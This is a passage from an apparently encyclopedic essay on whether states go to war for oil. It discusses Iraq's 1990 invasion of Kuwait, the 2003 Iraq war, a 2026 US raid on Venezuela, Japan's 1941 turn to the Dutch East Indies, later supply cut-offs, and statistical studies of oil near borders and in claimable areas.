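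*Crude Calculations* (2021) offers a different explanation, based on the productivity of the conqueror's own economy. It argues that existing theories cannot explain why powerful countries no longer conquer even states whose wealth is easy to extract. Productivity affects the profits of conquest in opposing ways, but one effect is that a productive country gives up more when it diverts people and money to fighting. If this is right, rich countries may leave oil alone because they have better uses for their people and money, not because oil is especially hard to capture. Conquest of all kinds has become rarer, so the absence of oil wars may reflect that general decline more than anything particular to oil.

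### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and declared it annexed within a week. This is the hardest case for Meierding's argument, because Iraq attacked a much weaker neighbour and took over its entire oil industry.

Greed is the most familiar explanation for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but it does not explain the timing. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), a study based on Iraqi, American and British archives, summarises the conventional view before disputing it. On that view, conquering Kuwait would have wiped out Saddam's debts, put a large part of the world's known oil under Iraqi control and given Iraq better access to the sea. Iraqi leaders had also claimed some or all of Kuwait several times since the 1930s. But none of this was new in 1990, and a greedy but patient ruler would have waited longer. Gause notes that Iraq had long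 been strong enough to take Kuwait, and that Saddam would have had a small nuclear arsenal if he had waited another year or two.

Iraq's finances explain the urgency better. The war with Iran had left Iraq with about $80 billion of debt. Kuwait was producing more oil than its quota from OPEC, the organisation through which exporters coordinate production. Kuwait wanted low prices so that the world would use more oil and put less effort into finding substitutes, but Iraq needed high prices to rebuild its economy and pay for its army. Iraq was producing roughly three million barrels a day, so every dollar off the price of a barrel cost it about $1 billion a year.

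In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait to forgive an $8 billion debt and to give it another $10 billion for reconstruction. The emir refused. The next month Saddam told other Arab leaders that Iraq needed $30 billion from the Gulf states, and reportedly added that if they did not give it to him, he would "know how to take it". On this account, Iraq wanted Kuwait's oil mainly to reduce how much of it reached the market.

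A deal should still have been possible, because the $18 billion that Iraq requested from Kuwait in January was small compared with the loss of the whole country. Kuwait may not have believed that Iraq would attack, or it may have feared that Iraq would use the money to strengthen its army and could then demand more. The second possibility is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

A third explanation is that Saddam invaded Kuwait because he feared the United States. Meierding accepts that Iraq was trying to escape an economic crisis but thinks this leaves out the larger motive. She draws on Iraqi government records that US forces seized in 2003. They show a belief, dating from the 1970s, that the United States was determined to contain Iraq and remove Saddam from power. By 1990 Saddam thought that Washington was deliberately causing the crisis by encouraging Kuwait and the United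 Arab Emirates to overproduce oil and refuse debt relief. On 25 July he met the US ambassador, April Glaspie, who failed to convince him otherwise. Meierding argues that he then saw conquering Kuwait as his only remaining way to survive.

*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* traces how this fear grew. In February 1990 Saddam told an Arab summit in Amman that the decline of the Soviet Union would leave the United States dominant for about five years, until countries such as Japan restored a balance. He expected Israel to use that period to start a war with American support. Several events in the same month seemed to confirm his suspicions:

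- The US government's Voice of America broadcast an editorial that listed Iraq among the secret-police states whose rulers history was turning against.
- The State Department called Iraq's human rights record "abysmal".
- A freeze on American agricultural credits continued. It was the result of a quarrel between US agencies over a banking investigation, but Iraqi officials took it for a political decision.

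In April, Saddam threatened to "make fire eat half of Israel" if it struck first. In May, Iraq's military intelligence warned of an imminent Israeli attack like the one that destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981.

There is good evidence that this fear was genuine. American, British and Arab officials discussed it at the time, and Israeli military intelligence later told the British ambassador that Saddam believed in the plot. The evidence that it caused the invasion of Kuwait is thinner. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a senior officer in Iraqi military intelligence, recalled that in March 1990 Saddam had accused Kuwait's ruling family of conspiring with the Americans to hold down oil prices and weaken Iraq before an Israeli strike. This account links the fear directly to Kuwait, but it comes from a memoir. Other statements date from after the invasion, when Saddam and his deputies had a strong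 motive to present it as self-defence. Tariq Aziz, for example, said after the war that the alternative had been to "be hit inside your house and destroyed".

The fear also led Saddam to attack despite the international costs. According to Meierding, the Iraqi records show that he expected the United States to try to force him out of Kuwait, but thought he would lose power if he did nothing. Meierding concludes that the American military presence in the Gulf, which was supposed to deter attacks on oil producers, made this one more likely by convincing Saddam that the United States wanted to overthrow him. This conflicts with the argument by de Soysa and colleagues that American protection keeps exporters safe. Both effects may exist, since forces that deter most governments from attacking can still provoke one that fears being overthrown.

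### Whether a gambit is an oil war

Meierding finds that Saddam was afraid and in financial trouble, and did not invade Kuwait simply because conquest would be profitable. Her classification of the invasion also depends on what counts as a war for oil. In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, she writes that fear of American hostility, "not oil aspirations", prompted the invasion. But fear and a desire for oil are compatible motives. Rulers rarely want oil for its own sake, and Saddam wanted control of Kuwait's oil because he was afraid, just as a greedier ruler would have wanted it for money or power.

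Japan's leaders thought the nation's existence was at stake when they seized the Dutch East Indies. Goldberg argues that excluding the case for that reason does not show that states won't fight for oil, since governments may well go to war over oil precisely when they believe the state is in danger. Goldberg calls the result of excluding it a reductio ad absurdum. The same reasoning applies to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, though Goldberg agrees with Meierding that the invasion was more about debt than oil.

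A fairer test of whether the invasion of Kuwait was an oil war is whether Iraq would have invaded if it had not wanted control of Kuwait's oil. By that test it was an oil war, because it is hard to see why Saddam would have taken the risk otherwise. Iraq would still have had an old territorial claim, a short coastline and a debt to Kuwait, but it had lived with the first two for decades, and the debt to Kuwait was only a tenth of what it owed. Conquering Kuwait could relieve Saddam's economic crisis, and frustrate the plot he believed in, mainly through its effect on oil prices and revenue. He probably wouldn't have invaded either if he had not been afraid of the United States or short of money. The desire for oil and these pressures were then both necessary, and there is no clear answer to which was the main motive.

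Meierding's requirement that oil be the main motive leaves some room for a classic oil war. A secure and solvent state could invade a weaker neighbour because the oil was worth more than the war would cost. If oil's value alone led to war, such cases should exist, because many weak states with a great deal of oil have had stronger neighbours. Meierding found none in almost a century, which suggests that oil's value alone does not lead to war. Saudi Arabia, for instance, has never tried to annex Qatar. But leaders seldom start a major war without some concern for their own security, so her definition excludes most of the cases in which oil was likely to matter.

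Under a looser definition that includes the invasion of Kuwait, the number of oil wars rises from zero to one. Counting the oil campaigns as well would add a few more, though those took place within wars that had already begun. States have rarely started major wars to get oil under any of these definitions, but whether they have ever done so depends on which one is used.

Meierding's account of what led to the Kuwait invasion is also useful, whatever we call the invasion. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* sets three conditions for a gambit. The attacker must believe that it faces a threat to its existence which foreign oil could help it resist, have an oil-producing neighbour that it can defeat, and have tried everything else to increase its oil supply or revenue. None of these depends much on the price of oil. A single case can't show that all three are necessary, but they suggest that a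 government's desperation is a better warning sign than a global shortage.

### Iraq in 2003

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, a country with enormous oil reserves. George W. Bush's administration had denied that it was after the oil, and Meierding (2026), in *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, notes that what followed was consistent with this denial. The occupation government left Iraqis in charge of managing their oil industry, and Iraq later passed very restrictive laws on foreign participation, contrary to what the administration wanted. But a state can fight over oil without planning to own it. Meierding's book allows that the Bush administration may have wanted a new government in Baghdad partly in order to change how Iraq managed its oil. A friendlier government might have produced more, for example, or stopped using oil revenue to threaten its neighbours. The treatment of Iraq's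 oil industry after the invasion is good evidence against a plan to seize it, but is not much evidence either way on this broader motive, because the administration could have hoped for such changes and failed to get them.

### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. Hours later, President Donald Trump named oil as a leading reason for the operation. He said the United States would "take back the oil" that Venezuela had "stolen from us", apparently referring to its takeovers of projects developed by American companies. He promised that those companies would invest billions of dollars. He then announced that the United States would manage all sales of Venezuelan oil and that he would personally control the revenue. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said this would continue "indefinitely".

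In 2020 Meierding wrote that countries do not actually "take the oil", a phrase she borrowed from Trump. Six years later, in *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, she acknowledged that by all appearances the United States had done so, and she used her four costs to explain how.

The operation was small enough to avoid most of the problems of an invasion. American forces struck Maduro's compound, radar and air defences in Caracas, and a few targets elsewhere, without damaging the oil industry. They then stayed offshore, so Venezuelans had few Americans to attack. Many governments condemned the raid, including China's and Brazil's, but none was going to fight the United States over it. Only China could have imposed serious economic sanctions, and Meierding judged that its interests in Venezuela were too small to justify a worse trade war.

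In her view, the administration overlooked the investment costs. Venezuela produced more than three million barrels a day twenty years ago and less than one million by January 2026, after years of mismanagement, corruption, decay and US sanctions. Restoring the old level would cost an estimated $100 billion over a decade. Trump said that American companies wanted to go in "so badly", but ConocoPhillips called it premature to speculate about investing, and Chevron spoke mainly about keeping its existing operations safe. Before the raid, Exxon Mobil's chief executive had said that Venezuela had expropriated his company twice and that Exxon would have to look at the economics.

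An extra two million barrels of Venezuelan oil a day, at $60 each, would bring in almost $44 billion a year before production costs. But companies would have to spend heavily for years before they earned much of that, and they would need to trust that whoever governed Venezuela by then would keep to the contract. Meierding argues that the generous terms Venezuela has to offer to attract this investment could also drive it away. Venezuelans regard oil revenue as their birthright and are likely to resist if foreign companies take most of it, and the resulting instability would scare investors off.

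Investment costs limit how much the United States could gain, but it can still control the oil Venezuela already sells. At $60 a barrel, 900,000 barrels a day are worth nearly $20 billion a year. Directing that trade requires tankers, banks and the threat of force, but no new wells. Meierding's theory concerns states that seize oil fields and have to run them. The United States instead took control of sales and left Venezuelans to produce the oil, which is a cheaper way to profit from another country's resources.

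Oil's role in causing the raid is less clear. Meierding lists other aims, including removing an illegitimate leader, putting pressure on Cuba, reducing migration to the United States, and pushing rival powers out of the Western Hemisphere. The US government also presented the capture as law enforcement and took Maduro to New York to face drug charges. Any of these motives might have been enough to prompt the raid without oil.

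Trump's own words are weaker evidence of an oil motive than they seem. Although leaders usually have reason to deny that they want oil, Meierding had pointed out in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* that an oil motive can be popular at home, because it suggests that the whole country will benefit, and that it can hide more selfish motives, such as a leader's wish for a boost in support. The decision to control oil sales is better evidence, because prosecuting Maduro did not require it. It shows that the United States wanted the oil revenue once Maduro was gone, but not that it would have left him in power if it had not wanted the revenue.

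The raid fits none of Meierding's five classes. It caused far fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, so it was not a war and could not be a classic oil war. It was not an oil spat, because the United States had no claim to Venezuelan territory, or an oil gambit, because the survival of the American government was not at stake. Her claim that states don't start major wars for oil therefore still stands. But the case counts against the broader idea that states do not take each other's oil. It also supports her explanation of why they usually refrain, since the United States acted where it could limit most of the difficulties that deter them.

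Meierding suspects that Venezuela will remain an outlier, though she warns that leaders who believe conquest is worthwhile may try it again. No other target that Trump has named, including Greenland, would serve as many American aims. She also expects other countries to resist more strongly elsewhere, so the United States could not ignore their opposition as it could in Venezuela.

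## Attacks made from fear of being cut off

A government that fears being cut off from oil attacks before its supply runs out, whereas one that wants oil for profit attacks when it expects to gain more from the oil than it would lose in the war. The government that fears a cut-off may attack even when it is unlikely to win, as Japan did against the United States in December 1941.

### Expected trade

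Liberal theorists of international relations hold that trade discourages war because fighting would interrupt it. Realists reply that a state that depends on trade is vulnerable and may fight to reduce that vulnerability. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that trade can have either effect, depending on whether leaders expect it to continue.

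In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a set of reviews of the book, Patrick Shea recounts Copeland's numerical example. A country produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. If it specialises for trade and then loses that trade, it produces only 85. Suppose a war would leave the country with 95. If its leaders see an 80 percent chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 105 to them (0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 85), so they keep the peace. If they see a 20 percent chance, peace is worth only 90, so they fight. The country trades the same amount today in both cases, so how much it depends on trade now can't explain the difference.

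A state that doubts its suppliers will keep trading with it may try to take control of resources elsewhere. If this alarms the suppliers and they restrict trade, the state has more reason to doubt them. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991, and reported support for it in 86.7 percent of cases. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, objects that the sample contains only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. It leaves out long stretches of peace, such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896, when trade may have kept the two sides from fighting. Fordham also notes that the book covers some cases in only a few sentences.

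Shea's own objection is that a country that loses its trade can reorganise its economy and eventually get back to 100, so the loss matters less to leaders who look further ahead. This objection is weaker for oil in wartime, because a country with little oil underground can't produce more by reorganising its economy, unless it can make enough fuel from coal.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that work like Copeland's does not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. Without independent evidence of what leaders expected, researchers can easily infer the fear of being cut off from the attack it is supposed to explain.

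### How great powers protect their oil

Kelanic (2020), in *Black Gold and Blackmail*, proposes two such features for oil. The petroleum deficit is the gap between the oil a state produces at home and the oil it needs for its strategic aims. Disruptibility is how easily an enemy could stop the state's imports by military means. Kelanic emphasizes blockades because a state refused by one exporter can usually buy from another, whereas a navy can stop shipments from all of them.

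Together, the deficit and disruptibility determine how vulnerable a state is to coercion, and so what cost and risk it will accept to protect itself. Muradova, reviewing the book, lists three kinds of response, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Self-sufficiency, for example by stockpiling oil
- Indirect control, for example through an alliance with an oil-producing state
- Direct control, which means annexing territory that has oil

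Kelanic expects conquest only from great powers with both a large oil deficit and highly disruptible imports. A state with a large deficit but safe supply routes can rely on less drastic measures. Kelanic tests this on eleven full case studies and two shorter ones, drawn from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan. In some of these cases the state protected its oil without going to war, as early Nazi Germany did through conservation and oil alliances.

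Goldberg, reviewing an earlier article by Kelanic, doubts that controlling oil fields keeps a state from being cut off. Britain sought control of Mesopotamia, now Iraq, after German submarines had threatened its oil imports in the First World War. But oil from the Middle East also had to come by sea, and Britain had dealt with the submarines by sailing merchant ships in convoys. Goldberg also points out that Kelanic's list of strategies omits buying from more suppliers, as Western Europe did after 1945.

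### Japan's road to the Dutch East Indies

Japanese officers feared being cut off from supplies long before it happened. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) traces the fear to the First World War. Kanji Ishihara, an army officer who studied in Germany from 1923 to 1924, concluded that a country must be able to endure a blockade to win a long war, and that Japan should therefore secure the resources of the Asian mainland. In 1931 Ishihara and other officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria and used it as a pretext to occupy the region.

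Manchuria had little known oil, so Japan also prepared by regulating its oil market. According to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*, a 1934 law gave the government power over oil imports, quotas and prices because the military thought the United States, Japan's main supplier, might become an enemy.

In July 1937 a clash near Beijing grew into a full-scale war between Japan and China. The United States and Britain both considered economic pressure on Japan. A British study that year identified oil as a weak point but found that Japan had large reserves, so sanctions would take one or two years to work even with American help. In December, after Japanese aircraft sank the US gunboat *Panay*, President Franklin Roosevelt considered an oil embargo and a blockade but decided that they might provoke an armed response.

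Over the next four years, American restrictions and Japanese expansion each provoked more of the other. In January 1940 the United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan, which left it free to restrict trade. In July it began requiring licences to export aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. In September Japan moved troops into northern French Indochina and signed a pact with Germany and Italy, and the United States stopped selling Japan scrap iron and steel. Okazaki and Okubo find that the scrap ban strengthened the hardliners in the Japanese army and navy.

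Japan was still receiving oil in 1940, when the United States supplied 76.7 percent of its petroleum imports and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, another 14.6 percent. Japan first tried to buy more from the Indies. The colony's government was in a weak position because Germany had occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, and it increased exports somewhat but refused most of what Japan asked for. In *Japan's target*, the historian Akira Iriye attributes the refusal to British and American pressure. The talks collapsed in June 1941.

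In July Japan occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the Indies and British Malaya. The United States froze Japanese assets on 25 July, and Britain and the Netherlands soon did the same. On 1 August the United States tightened export licensing so much that oil shipments to Japan stopped.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, published in The Globalist, says that State Department official Dean Acheson turned the asset freeze into an embargo while Roosevelt was away, and that Roosevelt let it stand, apparently for fear of looking like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and followed from a policy dating from the end of the First World War. In either case, American officials underestimated the danger. According to a 1941 State Department memorandum, Germany's invasion of the Soviet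 Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Indies.

Japan now had to rely on its oil stocks. *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) summarises a report by the US naval attaché in Tokyo, who put the total at between 6 million and 10.8 million tons and thought the higher figure more accurate. Japan used about 5 million tons of crude oil and 0.9 million tons of gasoline a year. At that rate the stocks would have lasted between one year and a little under two. Japan's leaders similarly calculated that they would run out within two years.

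Each month of waiting therefore weakened Japan, creating the kind of commitment problem that can make a declining state attack early. If Japan waited until its fleet had no fuel, it would have to accept whatever terms the United States offered. On 6 September the government and the emperor decided to go to war from late October unless diplomacy succeeded first. They later postponed the start to December.

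Diplomacy failed because the United States would not sell oil again unless Japan withdrew from China. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) argues that this demand amounted to asking Japan to give up its empire and its hopes of being a great power, which no Japanese leader would accept. Copeland thinks the decisive obstacle was Japan's refusal to promise not to attack the Soviet Union. On either account, Japan could have bought oil again only by giving up plans it valued more than peace.

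The Indies were the obvious substitute for American oil, but Japan might have been able to take them without attacking the United States. According to Iriye, Roosevelt did not fully commit himself when Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, asked him in August whether the United States would fight for the Indies. But Japan's leaders had come to believe that war with the United States was inevitable, and the American-held Philippines lay beside the sea route from the Indies to Japan. Record describes the attack on Pearl Harbor as a flanking raid to support the main operation, the conquest of Southeast Asia.

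Japan captured the Indies within months, but it still had to ship the oil home. Atsushi Oi, a naval officer, had warned before the war that this would be the hardest part, but he failed to persuade his colleagues. American submarines and aircraft sank between 20,000 and 70,000 gross tons of Japanese tankers in each quarter of 1943, and more than 200,000 in the first quarter of 1944. These losses support Goldberg's doubt about conquest, because Japan had covered its petroleum deficit but its supply was just as easy to disrupt as before.

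### Whether oil caused the Pacific War

*Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance* (Walker, 2024) treats the Pacific War as a resource war in which Japan fought for the oil of the Indies. Meierding classes Japan's conquest of the Indies as an oil campaign within a war that had begun for other reasons. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* adds that Japan, like Germany, turned to conquest only after exhausting every other way of meeting its needs.

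Part of the disagreement is about when the war began. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and, according to Maechling, had well over a million men there by the summer of 1941. If the Pacific War began with that fighting, oil did not cause the war, though it greatly widened it. But the attacks of December 1941 brought Japan into war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and those wars need a separate explanation.

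Japan's need for foreign oil was very probably a necessary cause of the war it began in December 1941. Without that need, Japan would still have been fighting in China and the United States would still have opposed it, but an oil embargo would have had no effect and Japan would have had no deadline. It might have gone to war anyway, since it also wanted the rubber and bauxite of Southeast Asia and hoped to drive out the European empires, but it is hard to see why it would have done so at that time against a country with about ten times its industrial capacity.

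The war in China was necessary too, because without it the United States would have had little reason to impose an embargo. Record calls Japanese aggression in East Asia the root cause of the war with the United States and the occupation of southern Indochina its proximate cause, and says that the embargo prompted the decision to invade Southeast Asia. This fits Copeland's spiral well, since Japan had invaded Manchuria partly to protect itself from a blockade, and its expansion then provoked the cut-off it feared.

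Shea thinks the timing is a problem for Copeland. If states fight because they expect to lose trade, Japan should have attacked before the embargo, not four months after it. But Japan still had enough oil to fight in December 1941, so its leaders were acting on a shortage they expected and had not yet felt, which partly answers the objection. Still, an embargo already in force is much stronger evidence of a coming shortage than a rumour of one, so the case doesn't show that states will attack on suspicion alone.

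Copeland also claims that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions about war. Fordham thinks Japan is a poor example of this. Assassinations and other pressures had helped to put uncompromising men in charge, and many of them were willing to fight a war they expected to lose. Other leaders with the same oil stocks might have accepted the American terms. The theoretical paper *Growth, Import Dependence and War* offers a more structural explanation. Theories of preventive war usually predict that the leading power will attack a rising one before it catches up, but in 1941 Japan, the rising power, attacked first. In the paper's model, this can happen when the rising power depends on strategic imports that its rival could blockade.

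### Germany and the Caucasus

Germany was also short of oil, but it made the shortage worse by invading the Soviet Union in June 1941. Until then its deficit had been moderate, partly because the Soviet Union was supplying it with oil under their 1939 pact. Goldberg asks why a country worried about oil would attack its major supplier and send a large part of its army to besiege Leningrad, far from any oil field. The most likely answer is that Hitler's aims in the east were much broader than oil.

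Oil did shape Germany's next moves. Time's wartime article *Hitler Missed the Tanker* estimated that German-controlled Europe might produce up to 100 million barrels in 1941, 30 million synthetic, but needed at least 115 million. Kelanic argues that Hitler decided in late 1941 to go for the Caucasus fields because of oil, and Goldberg finds this convincing. In the summer of 1942 German troops reached the small field at Maikop, where Soviet forces had wrecked the wells. The Germans never reached Grozny or Baku, which had far more oil.

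### Cut-offs that led to no attack

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. At the worst point, the non-communist world lost somewhat under a tenth of its oil supply, and the price rose from about $3 to nearly $12 a barrel. Oil companies sent the embargoed countries oil from elsewhere, which spread the shortage among all importers.

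The United States lowered its speed limits and pressed Israel and its neighbours to separate their armies, and most of the producers lifted the embargo in March 1974. Japan, which imported almost all its oil, called on Israel to withdraw from the territory it had occupied in 1967, and the Arab producers then declared Japan a friendly country and eased their restrictions. Importers later built up emergency stocks, which they coordinate through the International Energy Agency, founded in 1974. The transfer of wealth that began in 1973 was peaceful because the importers paid, and *Partial Hegemony* (Colgan, 2020) describes it as the largest peaceful transfer of wealth across borders in history.

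Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. It invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and European governments sided with Ukraine. Russia then cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria in April, and later to other countries. At the end of August it shut Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany. Wholesale gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. European countries bought liquefied gas by ship, much of it from the United States, and filled their storage to about 95 percent by November. They also used about 18 percent less gas between August 2022 and March 2023 than in the same months of the previous five years. A mild winter helped. The cost was enormous, but no European Union country attacked Russia, and European governments kept arming Ukraine.

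In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in energy equipment rather than as fuel. These metals are needed for the strong magnets in electric motors and many wind turbines, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and some car factories stopped production.

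The United States negotiated, and in June China agreed to issue more licences while the United States relaxed some of its own export restrictions. In October China announced much wider controls, but after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month, it suspended them for a year. Meanwhile, the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

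These cases fit the political scientist Emma Ashford's finding that exporters often threaten to use the "oil weapon" and importers fear it, but it seldom works (discussed in Vitalis, Andreasson and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 16-5*). The rare-earth controls were more effective, since they won concessions within months.

### What was different in 1941

Japan could not replace the oil it had lost. More than 90 percent of its imported oil had come from two sellers that now acted together, and the United States dominated world production. The Rising Powers Initiative notes that American power over the oil market has since shifted from production to control of the sea. As the number of producers has grown, it has also become harder for any group of sellers to cut a buyer off. That helps to explain why buyers did not attack in 1973 and 2022. But buyers did not attack in 2025 either, when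 they had hardly any other source of several rare earths, so dependence on a single supplier is not enough to cause an attack.

The concessions needed to restore the supply also differed. In 1941 Japan would have had to abandon a war it had been fighting for four years. In 1973 Japan had to change its position on Israel, and in 2025 the United States had to give ground on trade. Europe refused to meet Russia's political demands in 2022 but still didn't attack, because it could manage without the gas.

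Japan was also already at war, so its forces were using up its remaining oil. It could capture the Indies, which were close and whose Dutch rulers had lost their own country to Germany. Russia and China have nuclear weapons, which would probably have ruled out attacking them in 2022 and 2025, however severe the shortage. An army also couldn't easily capture China's advantage in rare earths, which lies mostly in refineries and skilled staff.

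The 1973 embargo is therefore the most informative of the later cases, because the United States was strong enough to seize Arab oil fields and seriously considered it. It may have held back as much because it risked a clash with the Soviet Union as because it might be able to buy oil elsewhere. Goldberg suggests that Japan's leaders thought their nation's existence was at stake in 1940 but not in 1973, and that this may be because Japan had become a democracy, the world economy had been transformed, or both. But by 1973 Japan also had no empire to defend, relied on the United States for protection, and had no forces capable of seizing a distant oil field.

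## Oil near borders and in disputed territory

Case studies can show why a particular government attacked, but measuring how much oil adds to the risk of conflict requires comparing many pairs of states. Oil producers differ from other countries in many ways besides having something worth taking. They may, for example, spend more on weapons, so comparing countries with and without oil isn't enough. Two statistical studies partly address this problem by taking into account where the oil is, specifically how close it is to a neighbour's border in one study and whether a neighbour could claim it in the other.

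### Distance from the border

Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) reasoned in *The geography of interstate resource wars* that if states fight to capture oil, fields near the border should tempt them most. An army that has to go further needs longer supply lines, gives the defender more chances to stop it and is more likely to meet a hostile population. Oil money could also lead to war by paying for weapons, but it buys the same weapons wherever the field is. So if war is more likely when oil is near the border, that suggests states are fighting to capture the oil.

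In their model, two countries share a border, and a war moves it a random distance in either direction. Each country then gets the oil on its side. Each also has other reasons for and against war, which change from year to year. These usually weigh heavily against war, because it kills people and costs money, but occasionally they favour it, for instance when an unpopular government wants to rally support. War happens if either country wants it.

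If only one country has oil, that country becomes less willing to fight, because it could lose the oil, and its neighbour becomes more willing. In the model, the second effect is larger. Suppose that without oil, each country would choose war in 3 years out of 100. Country A then finds oil near the border. The risk of losing it stops A from choosing war in the 2 years when it only slightly favoured war. Country B now also chooses war in years when it would otherwise have been slightly against it. Years when a country is slightly against war are more common than years when it slightly favours war, because other considerations usually weigh against fighting. If there are 10 such years for B, it now chooses war in 13 years out of 100 and A in 1, so the annual chance of war rises from about 6 percent to about 14 percent.

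In Caselli and colleagues' model, if two equally strong countries both have oil at the same distance from the border, each could gain as much from war as it could lose, and the risk of war is the same as if neither had any oil. The risk rises if one country's oil is closer to the border than the other's. Caselli and colleagues assume that the two countries can't make a deal, for one of the reasons Fearon and others had identified, and ask only how oil changes what they would gain from war.

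They tested these predictions on 606 pairs of countries that share a land or river border or are separated by at most 400 miles of water. For each year after 1945, they measured how far each country's nearest oil or gas field was from the other country's border or coast. They converted the distances to a scale from 0 to 1, on which each extra kilometre adds less than the one before. A field 100 km away scores 0.63 and a field 300 km away scores 0.95.

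Their main outcome, which they call hostility, counts years in which a pair was at war or at least one side used force against the other, such as in an attack, clash, blockade or seizure. It leaves out threats and shows of force. The average pair had a 5.7 percent chance of hostility in a given year, but was at war in only 0.4 percent of years.

Some countries fight more than others for reasons unrelated to oil, and some of these countries may happen to have oil near their borders. The main estimates therefore include fixed effects for countries, which give each country its own baseline level of conflict. The estimates then compare a country's neighbours with one another, for example by measuring whether Sudan clashes more often with neighbours that have oil near the shared border than with neighbours that don't. Fixed effects for years remove worldwide changes, and other controls include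 income, military capabilities, democracy, trade, alliances and how long the two countries have been at peace.

When neither country in a pair had oil, the chance of hostility was about 3 percent a year. When one country had oil at the border, the chance was three to four times as high. When the oil was very far from the border, the chance was about the same as with no oil at all. These figures come from the model with its controls held at their averages. In the raw data, pairs with oil closer to the border had fought more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.11). When both countries had oil, the risk was higher if the nearer field was closer to the border, as the model predicts, but the position of the other country's oil had no clear effect.

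A strong country may have insisted on a border that left the oil on its side. Caselli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only borders that states had settled before anyone found oil nearby, and again using only distances from coastlines, which no government can move. The results were similar. They also held when the researchers left out Israel, or left out fields that straddle a border. The total amount of oil a country produced or had in reserve rarely had a detectable effect on conflict once they accounted for location, which is evidence against the idea that oil leads to conflict mainly by paying for weapons.

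The study is less convincing about whether oil changes relations between two particular neighbours. A fixed effect for each country can't account for a country's grievance against only one neighbour. The natural remedy is to give each pair its own baseline, which compares the same two neighbours before and after one of them finds oil. When Caselli and colleagues did this, most of the estimates kept the same sign but were no longer statistically significant, because there were too few discoveries and border changes. Their evidence therefore comes mainly from differences between pairs of neighbours, and those differences may have other causes.

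A pair of countries with oil near their border may be fighting somewhere else along it. *Interstate resource conflicts* reports that Kenneth Schultz found the opposite effect in 2015 when he located the conflicts more precisely, although Strüver and Wegenast support the original result. In addition, borders changed in only 7.4 percent of the observations in which a pair was in conflict. Caselli and colleagues reply that leaders can fight for territory and fail to get it, and that they often overestimate their chances.

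### Areas that two states can claim

Neighbouring states are more likely to have competing claims to land near their border than to land farther away, so distance could partly be a proxy for claims. Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, separated the two.

Kikuta starts from the observation that states seldom have anything to fight about. The data cover 2,519 pairs of states from 1946 to 2001, all of which are neighbours or include a major power. The two states threatened or used force against each other in only 1.6 percent of the observations. In 96 percent of the rest, they had no recorded dispute over land, sea or an ethnic group. The records leave out disputes on other subjects, but they suggest that most states are at peace because they have no serious quarrel, not because they keep negotiating settlements. Fearon's bargaining theory explains why states that disagree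 usually avoid war, but most pairs have no serious dispute to bargain over.

The same may be true of oil. Germany has no accepted grounds for claiming Norway's oil fields, however useful they would be, and a German government that tried would find it hard to justify the claim at home or abroad. Kikuta therefore mapped the areas that each state could claim under international norms. An area is disputable if more than one state could claim it, whether or not they do. Including only areas that states had actually claimed would make the argument circular, because states that are already in conflict are more likely to make claims. Kikuta's map has three kinds of disputable area:

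- **Lost land.** A state can claim land that it has lost since June 1945, when governments signed the United Nations Charter. Former colonies don't count.
- **Land where its ethnic kin live.** A state can claim adjoining land across its border if people of its own ethnic group live there without political representation. Iraq, for example, could claim Iran's Arabic-speaking province of Khuzestan if Iran excluded the Arabs there from power.
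- **Overlapping seas.** A state can claim the sea within 12 nautical miles of its coast and the shallow continental shelf beyond it. From 1983, after states had signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it can also claim an exclusive economic zone, in which it controls the resources, up to 200 nautical miles out. An area is disputable where one state's shelf extends into another's territorial sea or economic zone.

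These rules predict real disputes reasonably well. Pairs with a disputable area were 34.8 percentage points more likely to have an actual dispute than pairs without one. But the rules miss some well-known claims, such as Venezuela's claim to the Essequibo region of Guyana, which dates from before an 1899 arbitration award. Kikuta's results held when the map included land that states had lost before 1945.

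### Giant finds as a natural experiment

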